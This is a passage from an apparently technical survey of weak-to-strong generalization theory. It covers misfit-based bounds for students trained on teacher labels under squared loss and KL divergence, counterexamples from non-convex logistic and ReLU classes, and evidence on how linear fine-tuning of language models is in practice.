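The measured risk is above the bound in all 24 cases, by the amount that the misfit overstates the gain. On Lipop this gap is between 0.04 and 0.17, which is small relative to risks of more than 1. On ESOL it is between 1.1 and 3.4, and four of the bounds are negative, although the risk is an average of squares and cannot be. Charikar and colleagues interpret the negative bounds as a sign that the error terms of their second theorem are not negligible. The target may lie outside the student's class,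 or the student may have had too few labels for a head with 768 features. These figures are not enough to tell which cause is responsible.

Charikar and colleagues also tested their rule of picking the student with the lowest bound. On Lipop it picks the best student, and its full ranking is only three swaps of adjacent students away from the true one. It also picks the best student on ESOL, even though the bound there is negative. On FreeSolv it picks the fourth best of eight, whose risk is 30% higher than the best student's. But choosing the teacher with the most features would have given the same choice on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, without using any true labels.

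Choosing by size probably worked because all the teachers had the same amount of pretraining. Xue and colleagues repeated the set-up with 150 teachers that had 64, 128 or 256 features and between 1 and 50 epochs of pretraining. Some of the smallest teachers produced better students than some teachers twice their size. Instead of size, Xue and colleagues used a measure of how much the student's features can express of what the teacher's features miss. They calculated it from the two models' features alone, without labels for the task, and it correlated strongly with the student's error on all three datasets.

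### When misfit measures a loss

Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models in the second and third synthetic set-ups, so that the model with the better features became the teacher. The plots of gain against misfit were then mirror images of the originals, with the misfit now matching how much worse the student was than its teacher.

Li and Cai's formula explains the reversal. If the teacher is perfect, t − s is exactly the part of the target that the student cannot represent, so the misfit is ε and the gain is ε − 2ε = −ε. The misfit alone therefore cannot show which model is better. The second theorem is consistent with the reversal, because its √ε term is large enough to cover the loss.

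The roles can also reverse without a deliberate swap. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the eight-layer student learned worse features than its two-layer teacher, and the misfit again measured a loss. Anyone who assumed the larger model was stronger would have mistaken that loss for a gain.

Testing both models on some true labels would reveal the mistake. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell a gain from a loss grows with the inverse square of the difference in risk, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. This number does not depend on how many features the student has.

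## Classification: cross-entropy and averages of classifiers

A classifier outputs probabilities, and developers usually train it with cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the projection theorem to classifiers by replacing the squared difference with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure of how far one prediction is from another.

A Bregman divergence is built from a strictly convex function ψ. Draw the tangent to its graph at y. The divergence is the height of the graph above that tangent at x:

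D(x,y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y).

It is zero when x = y and positive otherwise. Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives the squared difference (x − y)². Choosing ψ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the KL divergence between two yes-or-no predictions:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Unlike the squared difference, KL depends on the order of its arguments. KL(0.5‖0.99) is 1.61, while KL(0.99‖0.5) is 0.64. The first is larger because a prediction of 0.99 leaves a probability of only 0.01 for an outcome that happens half the time.

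If the true probability is p, the cross-entropy of a prediction q is KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which does not depend on q. The student's gain is therefore the same in cross-entropy as in KL. For two models f and h, write KL(f‖h) for the average over inputs, and write p* for the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). Any target, student and teacher then satisfy

KL(g‖t) = KL(g‖s) + KL(s‖t) + E[(g − s)(s* − t*)].

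This has the same form as the identity behind the squared-loss theorem, with log-odds in one of the two factors of the last term.

### The bound and the direction of KL

Suppose that the student's probabilities form a convex class containing the target, and that training finds the member of the class with the smallest KL(s‖t). By the same small-step argument as for squared loss, the last term of the identity then cannot be negative, which gives the Pythagorean inequality for KL:

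KL(g‖s) ≤ KL(g‖t) − KL(s‖t).

The student's risk is at most the teacher's risk minus the misfit, as with squared loss. Yao, Yang and colleagues independently proved the same bound in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025).

The misfit in this bound is the reverse KL divergence, KL(s‖t), where s is the student and t is the teacher. Ordinary training on a teacher's probabilities minimises forward KL, KL(t‖s), which differs from cross-entropy only by the teacher's entropy. The two objectives can select different students. Suppose the student has to give the same probability to two equally common inputs, which the teacher labels 0.5 and 0.988 (odds of 1 to 1 and 81 to 1). Forward KL is minimised by the average of the two probabilities, 0.744. Reverse KL is minimised by the average of the log-odds, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

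If the true probability is 0.8 on both inputs, the teacher's risk is 0.29 and the reverse-KL student's is 0.04. The gain of 0.25 equals the misfit. The forward-KL student's risk is even lower, at 0.01. The theorem guarantees that the reverse-KL student improves on its teacher, but not that it does better than the forward-KL student.

The same proof does not work for forward KL. If the student minimises KL(t‖s) over a convex class, the small-step argument shows that E[(g − s)(s − t)/(s(1 − s))] is nonnegative, but the bound requires E[(g − s)(s* − t*)] to be nonnegative. The two expectations are nearly equal when the student is close to the teacher, but can have different signs otherwise. Yao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a remainder like the difference between these expectations, and say that a proof for forward KL would need an additional assumption about it.

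They also give a version for finite samples and targets outside the class. Its sampling terms shrink as 1/√n, faster than the fourth-root rate in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. However, one step of the proof is not valid in general. In that step, an average of log-ratios is taken to be small because a weighted average of them is small, but log-ratios can be positive or negative, so they can cancel under one set of weights but not another. Replacing this step with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two probabilities by the square root of their KL divergence, gives the fourth-root rate again.

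### Logistic heads are not a convex class

A logistic head is a logistic classifier on frozen features, so an average of two logistic heads can also fall outside their class. For example, suppose there is a single feature with the values 1 and 2, and no intercept. A weight of 0 gives the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) at these two inputs, and a weight of ln 9 gives (0.9, 0.988). Their average is (0.7, 0.744). No logistic head produces this pair. Doubling the input squares the odds, so a head with probability 0.7 at input 1, or odds of 7 to 3, must have probability of about 0.845 at input 2.

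The bound can fail for such heads. Let the target be (0.5, 0.5), which the weight 0 represents exactly, and let the teacher's labels be (0.95, 0.96). The head with the smallest reverse KL has a weight of about 2.6 and predicts (0.931, 0.995). Its risk is 1.30, while the teacher's is 0.88. To predict close to 0.95 at input 1, the head has to predict well above 0.96 at input 2, and cross-entropy heavily penalises near-certainty when the true probability is 0.5. The target is in the class and training is exact, so the failure comes from the missing convexity.

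This conflicts with how Yao and colleagues apply their theorem. They say the convexity assumption covers linear functions and conclude that reverse KL guarantees a gain when a developer fine-tunes only the last linear layer. But the theorem requires the output probabilities to form a convex set, and the models in their experiments pass a linear score through the S-shaped curve.

### Training an average of k classifiers

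Mulgund and Pabbaraju's remedy is to enlarge the class. The set of all weighted averages of logistic heads is convex by construction, and it contains the target if a single head can represent it. In practice the student is a weighted average of k heads on the same frozen features, and training adjusts both the heads and the weights of the average to minimise reverse KL. With c classes,

KL(g‖s) ≤ KL(g‖t) − KL(s‖t) + O(√(c/k)).

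The theorem also requires that no head gives any class a probability too close to zero, which a developer can encourage by penalising large weights.

The proof treats a weighted average of any number of heads as the expected output of one head drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities. Drawing k heads this way and averaging them equally raises the expected misfit by at most a term of order c/k, so at least one set of k heads raises it by no more than that. The Pythagorean inequality then implies that a student with nearly the smallest possible misfit is close to the exact projection. Pinsker's inequality converts this closeness into a bound on the difference in risk, which introduces the square root in the error term.

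The constants are large. Suppose there are two classes and no head gives either a probability below 0.1. With k = 100 heads, the main error term in the proof is then about 2.2, which is more than the cross-entropy of always predicting one half (0.69). Reducing the term to 0.1 takes 50,000 heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's numerical calculations suggest a smaller constant, which would reduce the number to 5,000.

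Averaging can also remove the gain. In the example with the teacher (0.95, 0.96), an average of 8% the head (0.5, 0.5) and 92% a head with a weight of about 4.5 reproduces the teacher's labels almost exactly. A student that can represent such averages no longer does worse than its teacher, but it can copy the teacher, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the theorem applies to averages of classifiers from any class that meets its conditions on the target and on small probabilities, not just logistic heads. This could include deep networks with all their layers trained, and the student would then be an ensemble of k networks trained together. The guarantee would apply only if training came close to the lowest reverse KL that any k such networks could reach. Such an ensemble could probably also copy the teacher closely, which would leave very little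 guaranteed gain.

Reverse KL is difficult to minimize even for logistic heads. Cross-entropy is convex in the weights of a single head, but reverse KL is not. On a single example, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the head's linear score is s − t, which stays large when the student is confidently wrong. The derivative of reverse KL is s(1 − s)(s* − t*), which approaches zero as the student becomes certain, even if the teacher gives the opposite label. Gradient descent on reverse KL can therefore be very slow far from the minimum.

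### Experiments with frozen features

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiments with classification tasks of 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes, using averages of 100 heads. The gain was close to the misfit for every number of classes, with more scatter at 100.

The next experiments used heads trained on the frozen features of real pretrained networks. For text, the teacher used the smallest GPT-2 model and the students used the three larger ones. The text datasets were three sets of questions (BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA) and one set of product reviews (Amazon Polarity). For images, the teacher used AlexNet, an early image network, and the students used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The image datasets were CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000.

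On all four text datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. On both text and image datasets, students with a larger misfit had a lower loss. Each dataset had only one teacher, so a larger gain over the teacher always meant a lower student loss. Accuracy, which the theorem does not cover, also rose with misfit on both image datasets, and on three of the four text datasets it did not fall as the students got larger.

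The inequality did not hold on the real data, because the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju give lack of realisability as a major reason. Even students trained on the true labels had a substantial test loss, so the heads could not represent the target. To test this, they measured the teacher's and student's risks against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels. That student belongs to the student class, so using it as the target enforces realisability. The misfit then matched the gain much more closely.

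This is good evidence that the target was the main problem, but it also limits what a developer can learn from the misfit. In these experiments, the misfit estimated how much closer the student came to the best attainable student, rather than to the truth. A developer needs true labels to estimate the distance between the best attainable student and the truth.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju also varied the number of heads, k, from 1 to 100. As k grew, the excess of misfit over gain shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, where classes outnumbered heads by at least ten to one. The excess levelled off well above zero, as we would expect if most of the remainder came from targets outside the function class.

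The accuracies on text were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole networks. On ImageNet, the vision transformer did better than in Burns and colleagues' corresponding experiment, which used a single head and ordinary cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju changed both the loss and the number of heads, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

### What ordinary cross-entropy guarantees

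Logistic heads do form a convex set if we average their log-odds instead of their probabilities. For example, averaging the weights 0 and ln 9 gives ln 3, and the head with this weight predicts (0.75, 0.9). *Geometry of EM and related iterative algorithms* (2022) describes exponential families, which include this kind of model, as flat under this kind of averaging. This flatness gives an exact result for ordinary training.

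Let the student be a logistic head on features z, with no limit on its weights, and suppose it minimises cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities. The derivative with respect to the weight on feature z_j is E[(s − t)z_j], so this is zero for every feature at the minimum. If the target is also a logistic head on these features, then s* − g* is a weighted sum of them. It follows that

E[(t − s)(s* − g*)] = 0.

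Putting the three models into the general identity in the order teacher, student, target gives

KL(t‖g) = KL(t‖s) + KL(s‖g) + E[(t − s)(s* − g*)],

and since the last term is zero,

KL(t‖g) = KL(t‖s) + KL(s‖g).

*Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) calls the general form of this equation the generalised Pythagorean theorem. The equation requires neither an average of many heads nor a non-convex training objective. If a developer limits the size of the weights and the target satisfies that limit, the equation becomes an inequality whose left side is at least as large as its right.

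The result concerns the reversed risk, KL(s‖g), in which the model comes first and the target second. The student's reversed risk is lower than the teacher's by exactly the forward misfit. Its usual risk, KL(g‖s), can still be higher. The teacher (0.95, 0.96) and the target (0.5, 0.5) again give an example:

| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Usual risk | Reversed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.884 | 0.510 |
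| Student, forward KL | 0.896 | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.492 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.931 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 0.551 |

The student trained with forward KL has a reversed risk 0.018 lower than the teacher's, a reduction equal to the misfit, but its usual risk is 0.10 higher. So even with a realisable target, unlimited data and exact training, a logistic head trained in the ordinary way can have a higher cross-entropy than its teacher.

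The two risks are nearly equal when a model's predictions are close to the target, so they differ this much only when the teacher is far off, as it is here. The reversed risk is also a poor measure when the target probability is exactly 0 or 1, because it is infinite for any student that gives the wrong answer some probability. A logistic head with finite weights cannot represent such a target anyway.

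Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar pattern on synthetic regression tasks. They normalised each model's outputs into a probability distribution over the inputs. When they trained students with forward KL, the improvement in reversed risk was close to the forward misfit. The log-odds identity does not strictly cover these students, because their outputs were linear, rather than their log-odds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* also pairs forward misfit with reversed risk, in a bound that does not assume convexity but has an error term.

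For the usual risk, Yao and colleagues prove a bound that holds without convexity or realisability. The student's risk can be higher or lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times √KL(t‖s), so the bound does not guarantee an improvement. The constant is very large when models make confident predictions. The formula in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* gives a constant of about 9,800 if the smallest probability is 0.001, the value in that paper's experiments. A misfit KL(t‖s) of 0.01 would then allow the risks to differ by up to 980.

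### Forward and reverse losses on language models

The usual argument for reverse KL is that it makes the student concentrate on the teacher's confident predictions. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving little probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher, so the student spreads its probability over all such answers. Reverse KL heavily penalises giving probability to answers that are very unlikely under the teacher. In the example with the labels 0.5 and 0.988, reverse KL moved the student closer to the confident label. Favouring confident labels helps if they are more reliable than the uncertain ones. If a student can match the teacher exactly, both losses have the same minimum, so any difference must come from limits on the student or its training.

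Yao and colleagues compared the losses on CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, two datasets of paired responses in which the model predicts which response people or another model preferred. Students trained for one pass on 4,000 teacher-labelled examples, with three random seeds. Among GPT-2 models, reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student. Among models from the Pythia family, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Pythia teachers made fewer errors for reverse KL to filter out.

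*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later compared seven losses by fine-tuning all the parameters of GPT-2 models. Without added noise, most of the losses performed about as well as cross-entropy, and reverse KL was among those more likely to beat it. The paper then added noise by replacing a share of the teacher's probabilities y with 1 − y. With 10% to 40% replaced, the squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of the difference between distributions, was the most robust loss. At 50%, reverse KL did worse than cross-entropy for five of six teacher-student pairs on CAI-Harmless, but this ranking means little because every loss scored below chance there.

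Some experiments use reverse cross-entropy, which is not equivalent to reverse KL. The two differ by the student's entropy, which training can change, whereas forward cross-entropy and forward KL differ only by the teacher's entropy, which is fixed. Without the student's entropy term, the loss is linear in the student's probability, so an unrestricted student minimises it by assigning probability 1 to whichever answer the teacher favours, even if the teacher gives that answer a probability of only 0.51.

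Yao and colleagues derive a separate bound for reverse cross-entropy, with an added term equal to the logarithm of the number of classes. For two classes this term is about 0.69, the same as the cross-entropy of a classifier that always predicts one half, although they call it negligible.

The tendency towards certainty explains the results of an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, which moved all the training labels towards one half without changing which answer had the higher probability. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy remained highly accurate even when the labels were almost exactly one half, while the accuracy of students trained with ordinary cross-entropy fell rapidly.

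With unaltered teacher labels, the same paper's results were mixed. The models were GPT-2 and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, all fully fine-tuned. On CAI-Harmless, training with ordinary cross-entropy gave higher accuracy for five of six teacher-student pairs, by up to 1.1 percentage points. On HH-RLHF, reverse cross-entropy gave higher accuracy for all six, by up to 1.4 points. These comparisons use accuracy, which does not penalise overconfidence the way the cross-entropy in the theorems does.

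## A small ReLU network for which the bound fails

A student network with a trained hidden layer can end up worse than its teacher under squared loss, even when the student can represent the target, just as a logistic head trained with cross-entropy can. This can happen in a network with only one hidden ReLU unit.

### One hidden unit and two inputs

The network computes v·relu(wx), where v and w are its two weights. The input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each function can be written as a pair of outputs, with the output at +1 first. If w is positive, the hidden unit is zero at −1, and the function is (c, 0) for some number c. If w is negative, the hidden unit is zero at +1, and the function is (0, c). The function class is two lines that cross at (0, 0). It is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their average, (½, ½).

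Let the target be (1, 0) and the teacher (0.6, 0.7). The teacher's risk is (0.16 + 0.49)/2 = 0.325. The student can match the teacher's first label with (0.6, 0), which has a misfit of 0.7²/2 = 0.245, or the second with (0, 0.7), which has a misfit of 0.6²/2 = 0.18. The best fit is therefore (0, 0.7), which has a risk of (1 + 0.49)/2 = 0.745, more than twice the teacher's. For a convex class, the theorem would guarantee a risk of at most 0.325 − 0.18 = 0.145.

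The target is in the class, and the student has the smallest possible misfit over the whole distribution of inputs, so convexity is the only assumption that fails. The proof takes a small step from the student towards the target, and here that step leaves the class. The function a tenth of the way from (0, 0.7) to (1, 0) is (0.1, 0.63), which this network cannot represent. The function's misfit is 0.127, which is lower than that of (0, 0.7). A convex class would contain the function, so training would not have produced (0, 0.7).

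The network can fit only one of the two labels, and the best fit matches the larger one. If the teacher's labels were (0.7, 0.6) instead, the best fit would be (0.7, 0), and the student's risk would be 0.045, compared with the teacher's 0.225. This small change in the labels would make the student much better than its teacher instead of much worse.

### The starting point

Gradient descent adjusts v and w gradually without comparing the two lines, so where it ends depends on where it starts. The table gives the outcomes for very small steps.

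| Start | Student | Misfit | Teacher's risk − misfit | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w and v positive | (0.6, 0) | 0.245 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| w negative, v positive | (0, 0.7) | 0.18 | 0.145 | 0.745 |
| v negative and larger in size than w | (0, 0) | 0.425 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two units, w of opposite signs, both v positive | (0.6, 0.7) | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

When w and v both start positive, gradient descent reaches a local minimum with higher misfit but far lower risk than the global minimum. The bound holds exactly there. In the third row, v starts with the wrong sign. Gradient descent reduces w to zero before v changes sign, and training stalls at the zero function.

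If the starting values of v and w are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the first two students each occur with probability 3/8 and the third with probability 1/4. The average risk is 0.43, which is higher than the teacher's. A developer who trained the one-unit network several times and kept the run with the lowest misfit would get a risk of 0.745.

Adding a second hidden unit with w of the opposite sign lets the network output any pair of values on these two inputs, so its class is convex there and the theorem applies. But the student now copies the teacher, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. The network may still improve on its teacher if training does not use all of this flexibility. For example, if both units start with positive w and v, the student is again (0.6, 0).

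### A bound that holds at any stationary point

Gradient descent usually ends near a stationary point, where the derivative of the misfit with respect to every parameter is zero. A weaker bound holds there even without convexity.

For each parameter θ_j, let φ_j(x) be the derivative of the student's output at x with respect to θ_j. The derivative of the misfit is 2E[(s − t)φ_j], so at a stationary point

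E[(s − t)φ_j] = 0 for every j.

It follows that s − t has an average product of zero with every weighted sum of the φ_j. Now write g − s = p + r, where p is the weighted sum closest to g − s and r is the remainder. Let D be the root-mean-square size of r, √E[r²]. The part p contributes nothing to E[(g − s)(s − t)], so this average equals E[r(s − t)], which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at least −D√misfit. Substituting this into the three-function identity from the projection proof gives

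risk(s) ≤ risk(t) − misfit + 2D√misfit.

The bound holds with equality at the global minimum (0, 0.7). With w = −1 and v = 0.7, the derivatives are (0, 1) for v and (0, −0.7) for w, so their weighted sums all have the form (0, c). Since g − s is (1, −0.7), the remainder is (1, 0) and D = √½ = 0.707. The last term of the bound is 2 × 0.707 × √0.18 = 0.6, so the bound is 0.325 − 0.18 + 0.6 = 0.745. At the local minimum (0.6, 0), the weighted sums have the form (c, 0) and g − s is (0.4, 0), so D is zero and the bound is 0.08.

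The inequality also implies that the student's risk exceeds the teacher's by at most D². In the example, D² is 0.5 and the excess is 0.42. If the misfit is more than 4D², the student's risk must be lower than the teacher's.

For an unrestricted linear head, the φ_j are the frozen features and D² is ε, the lowest risk any such head attains. The condition is then the same as the earlier one for targets outside the class. For a network with a linear output layer, the φ_j include the features computed by the trained student's last hidden layer, so D² is at most the risk of the best linear head on those features. A developer with some true labels could estimate that risk by training such a head.

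The derivation assumes that the misfit is stationary over the whole distribution of inputs, so training on a finite sample or stopping early adds error terms. In a very large network, weighted sums of the φ_j may approximate almost any function. D is then close to zero, but so is the misfit at a stationary point, because the product of s − t with any such sum must average to zero.

### Nearly linear training

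If training moves the parameters only slightly from their starting values θ⁰, the network is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ_j (θ_j − θ_j⁰)φ_j(x),

where f₀ is the starting network and the φ_j are its derivatives at the start. The right-hand side is a linear head on fixed features, one for each parameter, added to a fixed function. The functions it can produce form a convex class, however deep the network is. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, picture this class as a flat space that touches the curved set of functions the network can represent.

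The neural tangent kernel of two inputs x and x′ is the sum of φ_j(x)φ_j(x′) over all parameters j, and it measures how strongly a gradient step on x′ changes the output at x. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network trains as its linear approximation would. This is called the lazy regime, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the network's internal representations in it as essentially frozen. Very wide networks can train this way, depending on the learning rate and the scale of their initial weights.

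In this regime the projection theorem nearly applies. If all outputs are bounded and the real student differs from the best linearised student by a root-mean-square distance of δ, the triangle inequality gives the same bound with an extra term of order δ.

But the target has to be in the linearised class, which is a stronger assumption than being in the network's full class. In the two-input example, starting with w negative gives a linearised class of functions of the form (0, c). This class is convex, unlike the full class, but it does not contain the target (1, 0). Realisability therefore fails, even though the full network can represent the target.

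A linearised network also has as many features as the original has parameters. With enough training, it can often reproduce the teacher's labels on all the training inputs. Any gain must then come from its behaviour on new inputs or from stopping training earlier.

In the other regime, feature learning, the derivatives φ_j change substantially during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* describes the kernel as evolving towards the target function, which can reduce the amount of data a network needs. A student has only the teacher's labels, so its features adapt to the teacher's function, including its errors. The flat approximation at the start no longer describes the functions that training can reach, and the final value of D depends on how the features have changed. Theorems about students with trained hidden layers, such as the one in *From Linear to Nonlinear*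 (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), are instead proved by tracking gradient descent in a specific network.

### How linear fine-tuning is in practice

Most students in weak-to-strong experiments are pretrained networks. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified network and finds that the pretrained starting point affects whether fine-tuning moves towards the lazy regime or towards feature learning.

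The accuracy of the linear approximation varies widely across language models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) linearised publicly released models around their starting parameters and measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and those of its linear approximation. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning on maths or code. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9, too large for the approximation to be useful. The supervised models' internal features also rotated further from those of their starting models.

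One of the two supervised models was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, so it is a student in the sense used here. Its result is direct evidence that training on another model's outputs can take a network far outside the lazy regime. The comparison does not show that supervised training always does so, because it used different models and datasets for the two methods. The amount of training also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that the linear approximation began to break down even for reinforcement learning when they trained for longer.

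Shorter fine-tuning on narrow tasks stays closer to linear. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Even with full fine-tuning, weights changed by about 1% or less on average in every group of parameters. Small weight changes can still alter the kernel, so the paper also compared a version of the kernel before and after training, in runs that computed gradients through only 100 token positions. The cosine similarity was between 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ and between 0.92 and 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where nearly all of the change happened in the first pass through the data. The paper says that these results do not establish exact laziness.

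Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains small additions to some weight matrices and freezes everything else. The kernel changed in size but hardly in direction, with similarities above 0.99.

A similarity of 0.99 still permits a noticeable departure from linear training. Wang and colleagues prove that if the similarity is at least 1 − a, training follows the original kernel, after a change of time scale, with an error at each moment of at most √(2a)/(1 − a) relative to the largest update that kernel could produce. This limit is 14% for a similarity of 0.99 and 33% for 0.95. These are worst-case limits, and the errors may partly cancel over a training run, but we cannot tell from the similarity alone whether they do.

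Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compared the predictions directly. They used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, with a penalty on moving away from the pretrained parameters. Assuming squared loss, their theory bounds the gap between the model and its linear approximation. The gap can grow with the length of training, and the penalty limits how fast.

| Penalty strength | CoLA: KL from linear version | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: KL from linear version | SST-2: accuracy |
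|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 79.7% | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 80.2% | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 74.6% | 0.32 | 89.3% |

CoLA asks whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2 asks whether film reviews are positive. A strong penalty brought the model closer to its linear version, and penalties up to a strength of 10 reduced accuracy only slightly. But the remaining differences are not small. A KL divergence of 0.21 is about the difference between predictions of 50% and 79%. A penalised student is also not an exact projection of its teacher, so the bound would not follow even if the model were perfectly linear.

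Linearity can also depend on which part of a task the model is learning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model and its linear version to stop using certain rules in a hierarchy. The two models began to change at the same time only for the lowest-level rules. For higher-level rules, the linear version was slower, which suggests that learning those rules depended on changes in the features.

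None of these experiments measured D or the distance between the target and the linearised class. Their results make it plausible that the projection theorem approximately describes some short fine-tuning runs, but unlikely that it describes long ones.

### Non-convex heads that followed the bound

Charikar and colleagues also tested classes that are not convex, which they made by adding a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid activation after the linear head. They used the synthetic set-up in which both models have pretrained features. In their plots, the gain still closely follows the misfit for all three activations.

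The stationary-point bound may explain why. Suppose the student is tanh(w·z) and the target is tanh(w_g·z), with the same features z. If the two weight vectors are close, g − s is nearly a weighted sum of the student's derivatives, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short distances. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the distance between the weights. For example, suppose a single feature is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the target weight is 0.5. D is 0.0042 when the student's weight is 0.6, and 0.0011 when it is 0.55, half as far from the target. A student that ends up close to the target should therefore nearly satisfy the bound, even though its class is not convex.

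For a ReLU head, D is exactly zero if the student and the target are active (above zero) on the same inputs, even when their weights are far apart, because both are then linear wherever they are not zero. The two-input example doesn't meet this condition, since the bad student is active only at −1 and the target only at +1.

The example belongs to one of the classes that Charikar and colleagues tested. If we fix v at 1, the network becomes relu(wx), a ReLU head on the single frozen feature x. The target and both minima are still in the class, and (0, 0.7) is still the best fit. So the bound can fail for ReLU heads, and the experiments indicate only that it did not fail noticeably on randomly generated tasks with fairly good features. The experiments also used a single random seed, so they don't establish how much the results depend on the starting point.

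### Convexity along a single line

The projection proof still works for a non-convex class if the line segment from the student to the target lies in the class and the student is a local minimum of the misfit along that segment. The student (0.6, 0) meets this condition, since every function between it and (1, 0) is in the class.

Constant targets meet the condition for every student. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the functions that a network can represent form a star-shaped set whose centres include the constant functions, which means that the segment from any constant function to any other function in the set stays inside the set. The bound therefore holds for a network with the smallest possible misfit if the target is constant, though useful targets rarely are. If the target in the example were (0, 0), the student (0, 0.7) would have a risk of 0.245, exactly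 the teacher's 0.425 minus the misfit of 0.18.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, rely on a similar relaxation for a different training method. The teacher repeatedly learns to predict the student's errors, and the student uses those predictions to correct itself instead of copying the teacher's labels. They bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the final student is than the best student in its class, in terms of how inaccurately the teacher estimates those errors. The main proof assumes a convex objective, including a convex set of possible predictions, but they point out that the bound needs convexity only along the line between the final student and the best one.

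They state this relaxation for their own method, not for their separate bound for students that copy labels. Their method also requires examples with true labels, which the teacher uses to learn the student's errors. In their experiments, the method worked well with a two-layer ReLU student of 128 hidden units, whose function class is not convex, while students that copied the teacher's labels tended to inherit its systematic errors.

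A condition on one line is much weaker than convexity, but it is harder to check because the line runs from whichever student training produces to an unknown target. In the two-input example, the condition holds for one starting point and fails for another.

### Very wide networks with limited output weights

Some classes of networks are convex, such as the class of two-layer ReLU networks with any number of hidden units, where each unit's input weight vector has length 1 and the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most B. The average of two such networks is a network that has the hidden units of both, with all the output weights halved. The absolute values of its output weights still add up to at most B, so it belongs to the class.

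This is consistent with the result of Petersen and colleagues, which concerns networks of a fixed size with no limit on their weights. A network with k units can also approximate any member of the wide class. If the inputs are bounded, the mean squared difference is of order B²/k, by the same sampling argument that bounds the error of averaging k classifiers.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, encourages networks of this kind. A ReLU unit computes the same function if we double its input weights and halve its output weight. For a given function, the penalty is smallest when the input weights and the output weight have equal size, and the penalty is then proportional to the product of their sizes. Penalising squared weights in a two-layer network therefore amounts to penalising the sum that B limits. The theorem would still require that training find the best fit in the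 class, which gradient descent on a finite network may not do.

The two-input example shows how small the guaranteed gain can be. With input weights of length 1, the only units are relu(x) and relu(−x), so the class contains every pair (a, b) with |a| + |b| ≤ B. For B = 1, the class contains the target (1, 0) but not the teacher (0.6, 0.7). The best fit is (0.45, 0.55), with a misfit of 0.0225 and a risk of 0.3025, so the bound holds with equality. This gain is less than a tenth of the one-unit network's gain from a good starting point. If B is at least 1.3, the student copies the teacher and gains nothing, and if B is below 1, the class does not contain the target.

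## Linear regression: what the student filters out of the teacher's errors

A student that can represent its teacher exactly may still improve on it, as long as training doesn't produce an exact copy. In linear regression, a penalty on large weights or a shortage of labelled inputs can prevent exact copying. Both weaken the teacher's function more in some directions of the data than in others. The student improves on the teacher if the directions weakened most contain mostly the teacher's error.

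### Shrinking every direction twice

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of features, f(x) = Σ_j b_j x_j, and the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, both in general and in the training sample. Each feature is then a separate direction of the data, and its variance λ_j is called its eigenvalue. If the target has coefficients g_j, the model's risk is

Σ_j λ_j(b_j − g_j)².

Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty cΣ_j b_j². The effect is to multiply the unpenalised estimate of each coefficient by

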